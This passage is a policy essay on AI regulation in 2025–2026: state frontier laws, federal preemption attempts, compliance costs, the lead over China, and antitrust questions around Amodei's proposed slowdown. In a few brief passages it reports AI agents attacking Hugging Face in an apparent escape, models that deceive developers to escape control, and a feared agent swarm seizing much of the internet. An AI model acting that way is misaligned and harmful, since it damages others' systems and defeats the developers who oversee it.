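The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has more time than this suggests. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They argue that new AI methods may arrive quickly but organisations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people.

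They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing and limits on open models. Such policies are hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. Safeguards inside a model also have limits, because the model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email might come from a salesman or a scammer. The recipient's email filter can detect the suspicious link and unfamiliar sender, so it may be a better place to stop the fraud.

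Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever causes it. Measures to build it include better software security, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on risks. They therefore accept transparency rules that many libertarians dislike, but reject the licences that some safety advocates want. Ball and Ramakrishnan also call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely.

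But unless the government pays for resilience or charges the developers for it, hospitals and other potential victims have to pay, which is much the same unfairness that Bonta complained of in his suit against OpenAI.

### If capability outruns diffusion

Resilience and distributed learning both take time. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. Watching the largest developers might give two years' warning before small companies could afford it. Software firms could prepare a lot in that time, but a water company that replaces its control systems every fifteen years could not.

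The attack on Hugging Face is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because no customer had adopted the agents that carried it out. Slow adoption delays many of AI's benefits and some of its accidents, but it doesn't protect against an escape or a deliberate attack. They could reply that ordinary security, such as proper isolation and fewer permissions, would have contained the agents. That may well be true, but someone still has to make the developer take those precautions, and resilience outside the company cannot do that.

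Ball expects more of the important decisions to concern models that companies use internally before release. The public cannot learn from a model it has never used, so distributed learning would then depend on what developers disclose. If they disclosed little, everyone else would be debating older models, and OpenAI would have the kind of private knowledge that Ball does not want officials to keep to themselves.

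## States or Washington: who should make the rules

States currently determine how much frontier developers must disclose. California's SB 53 is in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Since May 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to suspend or replace such laws, and other Republicans have done much to stop these attempts. Investors, dominance nationalists and most libertarians want a single national policy, and some of them want it to contain very few rules. Populist nationalists and many Republican governors want states to keep their power to regulate AI.

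### What a president can do without Congress

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt a state's AI law by passing a statute that overrides it. Even if the statute doesn't list the laws it displaces, a court may find a state law preempted because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, or because Congress meant to take over the whole subject. Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only with regulations that Congress has authorised them to make.

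An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and does not override state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this point against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right about the order, but a president can pressure states in other ways. The Justice Department can sue them, and agencies can use their existing powers and add conditions to grants where Congress gave them discretion. A state that expects years of litigation may well change its law before a judge rules on it.

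Congress's power over the states is also limited. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures. A moratorium that forbids state AI laws without replacing them looks a little like that ban. But the Court approved of the federal law deregulating airlines, which gave them a right to operate free of certain state rules, so a carefully worded moratorium would probably survive.

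### The moratorium and the vote of 99 to 1

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to use. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no.

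Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties, as EPIC notes, along with hundreds of state legislators. Democrats were also divided. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis supported the moratorium, while Attorney General Phil Weiser opposed it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium, but at the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that spared state laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and likenesses. Even these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups expected companies to use that wording to challenge such laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying states should stay free to protect their citizens until Congress had passed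 its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The count exaggerates the opposition, since many of the same Republicans had seemed ready to pass the whole bill with the moratorium in it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz was going to lose, and anyone who voted to keep the moratorium would have had to defend an unpopular vote that achieved nothing. The vote is better evidence that few senators would publicly defend a moratorium that offered the public nothing in return.

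In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

### The parts of the December 2025 order

The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Justice Department memo that set it up repeats the order's objection to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and lists legal grounds for suing, the first being that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all of those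 pigs live in other states. A state law may affect companies elsewhere so long as it doesn't favour local ones, and SB 53 mostly burdens companies with headquarters in California.

The order also threatened states' broadband funding. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose whatever was left of their share of a $42 billion broadband programme after they had paid for building networks. But *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, published by the law firm Jenner & Block after 24 April, notes that the department had still not released the list. Without the list, the funding condition cannot be applied, and it is not clear that any state has lost money. The threat may still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

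The order also assigned tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override state ones. But Congress created the agency to regulate telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, and its authority over AI developers is doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft's theory, a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is requiring the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The draft uses Colorado's AI Act as its example and calls such a law "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with the federal scheme.

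By then Colorado had already repealed that law, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A policy statement also does not bind a court, because it only explains how an agency reads the law. The theory stretches the idea of deception, because a company could tell its customers exactly how it had adjusted the model.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers for a bill. On 20 March 2026 they issued recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". This is the least dramatic part of the order but potentially the most important, because a statute could do what the rest of the order cannot.

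### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 act was the only state law Trump's order singled out. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in results between racial groups or between men and women. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

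The Justice Department (2026) moved on 24 April to join the case, but only on the equal protection claim. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintentional disparities, and that the act exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The second objection seems legally stronger to me, because American employment law has treated some unintended disparities as discrimination since 1971.

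Neither argument would help against SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which do not mention discrimination. The case is therefore a weak test of whether Washington can overturn frontier safety laws in court.

No judge has ruled on the merits. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser all asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice to people when AI helps make a decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the pause also covers the replacement and lasts until two weeks after the court rules on a new request from xAI. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so Colorado may not be able to enforce it when it does. Business groups were still asking Weiser to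 revise the detailed rules in late October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The administration can claim only partial credit for Colorado's retreat. The legislature had postponed the 2024 act before xAI sued, and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it.

A second case is more awkward for Republicans. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which produces realistic fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban on free speech grounds a few days before it took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI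 LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Blackburn left her deal with Cruz in order to protect laws against this kind of abuse, and it is hard to imagine her or Hawley defending the administration's side.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill preempting state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, according to *Congress Should Do Something*, an assessment by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock 2026). On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

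The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud, and rules on how people sell or use a finished model. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call observed that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

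In exchange, Congress would have enacted much of what those states require. A company with revenue above $50 million that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a report with each new model. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have needed a public safety framework and an outside auditor with a federal licence. Unlike an Illinois auditor, this auditor would also have judged whether the company's precautions were adequate, first within a year and then every six months. Bullock likes this but points out that the draft left unclear what would happen to a company whose precautions were inadequate.

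The draft's reporting rules were stricter than the states' in one respect and looser in others. An accident counted even if no one was hurt, so the draft would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not. But it left out models that deceive their developers to escape control, and it allowed 15 days for most reports, where New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Each day of a violation counted separately, so a developer that ignored the law for a month could have owed $30 million.

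Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", and his group advertised against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified taking away the states' powers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That was an exaggeration, since the draft would require audits that no federal law requires today.

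Unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have required employers to give workers 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But many state laws on AI in hiring put duties on both the developer and the employer, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Unions had reason to worry that the developer's duties would disappear under the draft.

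How much state law would have disappeared depends on how courts read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Bullock expects judges to consider what a state law does, not just its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only Washington may do. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Although the ban concerns a product on sale, a court might treat it as a preempted rule about development if a company can comply only by retraining the model.

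Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He would support a version that replaced state safety laws with federal ones and left other state laws alone. This seems a fair exchange, provided Congress keeps the federal rules up to date. Otherwise, rules that suited the models of 2026 could still be the only safety rules in force in 2029.

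### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan accepted part of this criticism. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would preempt state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill targets laws like SB 53, but also that it bars "new substantive obligations". California could argue that duties already in force are not new. The bill also moves towards the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, because its stricter duties depend partly on whether a company has spent $1 billion or $10 billion on AI development over three years.

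On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an updated summary with a much bigger change. It calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides a state law only if the state law is less protective.

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months |
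| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Similar duties with yearly audits, and federal power to suspend a dangerous model |
| Trahan's update, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | An updated version of the FRONTIER Act |

Floor preemption would resolve Carson's objection but remove most of what Obernolte wanted. If the federal deadline for reporting an accident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, and a developer would have to follow both governments' rules on everything else. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. A state might require faster reports from fewer companies, and it is unclear whether that would protect people more or less.

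The FRONTIER Act competes with the White House's March recommendations, Blackburn's bill, and the Senate negotiators' September draft, which would combine preemption with a power to block unsafe models. None of these has become law, and bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can settle the matter alone. Jung, who works for the free-market group TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan bargain. After the elections, Republicans will have to concede more to get one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

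This choice is unwelcome to libertarians. A Republican Congress might have preempted state laws while imposing few federal rules. Libertarians may now be offered federal rules that leave most state laws in place, and some could reasonably prefer the present arrangement.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

Supporters of federal preemption usually begin by citing the large number of state AI bills. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But most bills fail, and many of those that pass have little to do with building frontier models. A recent Connecticut law, for example, requires employers to tell the state whether AI played a part in a mass layoff.

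Only three states have passed frontier safety laws of the SB 53 type. Trahan's office and Bullock together name about five other measures that the June draft would have displaced, including California's requirement that developers summarise their training data, a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's new act. It is harder to tell how many child-safety laws for chatbots also cover model development. A frontier developer therefore faces perhaps eight to a few dozen state measures on how it builds models, not 50 separate regimes.

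The three frontier laws also resemble each other closely. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest rule, because no state forbids what another requires. It can publish one safety framework, report every serious accident within 72 hours (or 24 if lives are in immediate danger), hire the auditor that Illinois requires, and file the ownership details that New York and Illinois ask for. This takes lawyers and some money.

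These laws place few duties on startups, which are more likely to struggle with varying rules on chatbots, hiring software or training data. Obernolte's bill has been narrowed and now leaves most of those rules alone, so the kind of preemption most likely to pass would do little for the small companies its supporters often mention.

Thierer's complaint that California and New York would set policy for the whole country is harder to answer. A developer cannot sensibly build one model for California and another for Texas, so it will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Texans then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. This weakens self-government, though Texans would probably object less to a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan than to one that lets officials stop a model from being trained.

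### What the states' experiments have produced

Defenders of state laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try "novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". The claim that other states face no risk fits frontier AI badly, for the reason Thierer gives and Chilson illustrates with his joke about escaping fumes. The idea of states as laboratories has held up better. Bullock found that the June draft had taken some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and its audits followed Illinois's lead. Congress had passed nothing of the kind in the three years since Altman urged the Senate to require licences.

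The experiments have produced few results so far, however. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. A three-year ban starting in 2027 would have ended that experiment before the first audit, although the federal draft would have started its own audits sooner.

The states are also less equipped than Washington for some of the work. Bullock expects Illinois's vague auditing standards to let auditors compete for clients by being lenient. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules against this, and it has far more experience of running such programmes. California has no realistic way to make xAI say more in its safety framework, which Bullock calls "barebones". Washington also has the intelligence agencies and laboratories that can test whether a model can help with weapons. Officials might not use these advantages, since Lutnick, the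 commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of warnings about AI safety.

The patchwork of state laws could become a serious problem soon if California passes AB 1 and gains the power to suspend models. Companies would face conflicting decisions if New York then approved a model that California had suspended, and their secrets would be more likely to leak if each state gave its own evaluators access to them. AB 1 might well survive under Trahan's November proposal as the more protective law, but much of it probably would not survive under her July bill.

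## What rules cost: startups, incumbents and the lead over China

Conflicting orders from two states would be expensive for a frontier developer, but opponents of regulation usually make broader claims. They argue that rules crush startups, that large AI companies spread fear to shut out competitors, and that any delay lets China take the lead. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

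### What compliance costs a small company

Some evidence supports a16z's complaint that compliance weighs more heavily on startups. A 2019 study for the state of California estimated that the state's new consumer privacy law would initially cost a company with fewer than 20 employees about $50,000 and one with more than 500 employees about $2 million. The larger company would pay 40 times as much but might easily have 1,000 times the revenue.

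Forecasts for AI rules vary much more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, which might cost €170,000 to build. The Center for Data Innovation, which disliked the act, put the cost to a small company at up to €400,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the company is assumed to have a formal quality management system already. A company that has one, as a maker of medical devices probably does, needs only to extend it. A five-person startup would probably have to set one up, which the Commission's consultants thought could cost €193,000 to €330,000.

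These forecasts are fairly good evidence that a law like Colorado's original AI Act could hurt small companies. We can learn little from them about SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which cover far fewer companies.

Suppose a startup with $3 million in annual revenue spends $500,000 on training a model. If it rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it gets 250,000 hours and about 3.6 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 0.4 percent of the 10^26 operations at which the three state laws begin to apply. The startup would have to spend nearly $140 million to reach that threshold, and most of the duties still wouldn't apply until its revenue passed $500 million. It has more reason to worry if it adapts a very large open-weight model, because SB 53 adds the computation of the original training run to that of later changes.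 The startup might not be sure whether another company's run counts, but if it does, the startup would owe only the simpler report.

If the full duties did apply and cost $1 million a year in staff and auditors' fees, they would take a third of this startup's revenue, compared with 0.2 percent for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Sacks and a16z are therefore right that a frontier law without exemptions could ruin small companies, but the laws states have passed include them. In comments on a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) estimated that there are roughly five frontier laboratories.

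California's AB 1 would weaken this protection. At the same prices, reaching its threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Such a startup could therefore fall under the bill unless the final text also exempts companies with low revenue.

Rules may also cost startups money indirectly, since most of them build on another company's model. Compliance paperwork adds little to the price of that model, but delay is expensive. If a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year and a new model would raise sales by 10 percent, each month of delay costs it about $83 million in sales, and the startups that are its customers wait too. A licensing rule could therefore do real economic damage even if it exempted every startup. The proposal for CAISI tests limits this cost by setting a deadline, after which a developer may release its model even if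 the agency hasn't finished. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, as a result, an understaffed CAISI would do little to hold up releases.

### Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture

In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic's Jack Clark compared AI to a real and mysterious creature and urged people to be appropriately afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for most of the states' rush to regulate. A week later Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

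Campaign groups sponsored SB 53, and most of the states' other AI bills did not concern frontier models, so the claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws is wrong.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, but some facts help distinguish sincere worry from an attempt at regulatory capture. Amodei was already working on research into AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company to protect. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would also ask for duties that fall on them, but the duties in SB 53 fall mostly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, and the record on SB 53 supports that claim.

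The accusation is stronger when it concerns open models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for a federal power to block models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It also quotes his earlier warning to senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path". A developer that publishes its weights cannot patch them later, so a cautious regulator would probably be stricter with it than with Anthropic. Anthropic could then keep selling its models while a free competitor waited for approval. Amodei has since said he wants to leave room for open-weight models. If Anthropic backed a bill that let small developers publish models well behind the frontier without a test, that would be good evidence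 that he meant it.

Anthropic also has more to protect than it did in 2025. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doesn't want Amodei to design it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Both describe a motive, which isn't evidence that Anthropic acted on it. But even an honest company can persuade Congress to pass a law that protects incumbents, so the details of a bill matter more than its proposer's sincerity. On the present evidence, the charge of capture is weak against the disclosure laws, and plausible but unproven against a power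 to approve releases.

### How far behind is China?

In June 2026 Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). His figure is reasonable, since Epoch AI had calculated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

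Such figures compare how long each country took to reach the same test scores, and they can be wrong in either direction. They usually cover models that outsiders can use, so they miss any lead in models that American companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A Chinese developer may also look closer to its American rivals than it is if it trains its model to do well on popular tests or trains it on an American model's answers.

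In July 2026, a month after Sacks's warning, the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Strong Chinese models make Americans more anxious about falling behind, but they are poor evidence that American rules are to blame. While Moonshot was developing Kimi K3, its American rivals were mostly free to go as fast as they liked. The government had done almost nothing to hold back their releases apart from the June export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and SB 53 required little more than disclosure. Sacks also supported chip sales to China, which threaten the American lead more directly than a duty to publish a safety plan.

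How much a rule would reduce the lead depends on whether it delays releases or development. If every American model had to spend a month in testing before release, a seven-month lead in products on the market would shrink to six months. Later models would not add to the loss, because the company could train the next one while it waited. A rule that slowed development itself would be more dangerous because the loss would grow every year. If American progress became 10 percent slower and China's did not, the United States would lose about 1.2 months a year, and its seven-month lead would be gone in under six years. Some rules might lengthen the lead, such as a requirement to guard model weights properly, which would make them harder for Chinese spies to steal.

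Sacks also leaves out China's own rules when he describes American models waiting for approval while Chinese developers go ahead. In effect, a Chinese chatbot needs official approval before its launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to register it with the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment first if it could influence public opinion. Their models must respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

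China's rules mainly serve censorship, and they do not cover research or models that a company uses only internally. They would not have prevented an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under rules that are in some ways stricter than any American state's. That is fairly strong evidence against the claim that any approval process would make the United States lose the race. It is weaker evidence about a long safety review, because checking a model's political answers probably takes less time than finding out whether it can help build a weapon.

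### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a leading developer, asked for more than a month of testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' abilities. He gave two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

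Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thought an extra year or two would now be valuable. He did not want training to stop. His plan had three steps:

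1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already have government supervisors who work in their offices. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
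3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The third step matters more than its position suggests. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two without giving up America's lead, but Sacks estimates that lead at less than a year. On that estimate, a slowdown of a year or more by American companies alone would use up the whole lead, so the plan also depends on the chip controls or on China slowing down. Amodei has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that falls far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

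The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit the proposal well. If only the leading companies slow down, the companies behind them catch up, which incumbents don't want. But an agreement would favor whoever was ahead when it began if it made newcomers pass tests designed by the leaders, or if it preserved the current gaps between companies.

President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for a slowdown within days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that he saw AI chiefly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies considered the executives' fears exaggerated or self-serving. At the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and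 board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Constantin reported that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier and could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. He rejected the government approval process they wanted and the exemption from antitrust law, which he said was "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was independent.

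Altman supported the idea of slowing down. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### When rivals may agree

Sacks advises the companies to "agree" but skips over the legal difficulty. Any company may slow down by itself, but section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well be one.

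American courts treat a few kinds of agreements between companies, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", which means that the companies may not defend them by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements, usually including common safety standards, under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to limit the pace of progress is legally riskier because it resembles a limit on output. Even the Mercatus Center, which told the antitrust agencies that cooperation in AI can be good for competition, listed "the suppression of innovation" among the signs of a harmful agreement.

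The companies could not easily defend the agreement by saying that it made people safer. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In 1969 the Justice Department treated a slowdown itself as the offence when it accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Pollution controls protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to delay something he thinks endangers it, but it isn't clear that a court would let that difference decide the case.

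Fear of antitrust prosecution may already discourage useful cooperation between AI developers. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would be hard to do without talking to competitors about the pace of development. A second Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help with shared tests and incident reports but less with a slowdown, and private citizens could still bring antitrust suits.

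Companies may always lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, and obeying a law that sets their pace is not conspiracy. Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow one for certain conversations about safety, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies that may discuss how fast to release models could easily discuss prices too. An exemption that covered only named topics, required a government observer in the room and expired after a year or two would be much harder to abuse.

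Trump and Sacks have rejected both a law and an exemption, so any company that slows down does so alone and risks losing customers to its rivals.

### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's proposal. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and argue instead that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof that they went ahead anyway. They do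 not allege that the fears about safety are fake.

The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea doesn't prove one. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is more useful to them, but the companies may only have discussed safety standards. The subscribers will also have difficulty showing what they lost, since they would have to compare the models they received with better ones that nobody built. By early October no court had allowed them to represent other customers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). The suit looks fairly weak for now, but it would become much stronger if the companies signed a schedule.

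On 12 November four nonprofits sued for the opposite reason, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the complaint by Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund relies on recent cyberattacks by AI agents and on the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits wrote that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

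The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the five practices they call unlawful. No statute forbids either by name, so the nonprofits will have to show that these practices break a more general law or are unfair. They must also show that they themselves have lost money or property. California's highest court made that easier in 2023, when it ruled that the resources an organisation spends fighting a practice can count as such a loss. Even so, a single state judge would probably hesitate to halt a national industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it.

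Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would carry on. He asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to govern the general pace of the frontier. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. The speed limits would be the part most likely to make the United States lose its lead over China.

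## What the military may demand of an AI company

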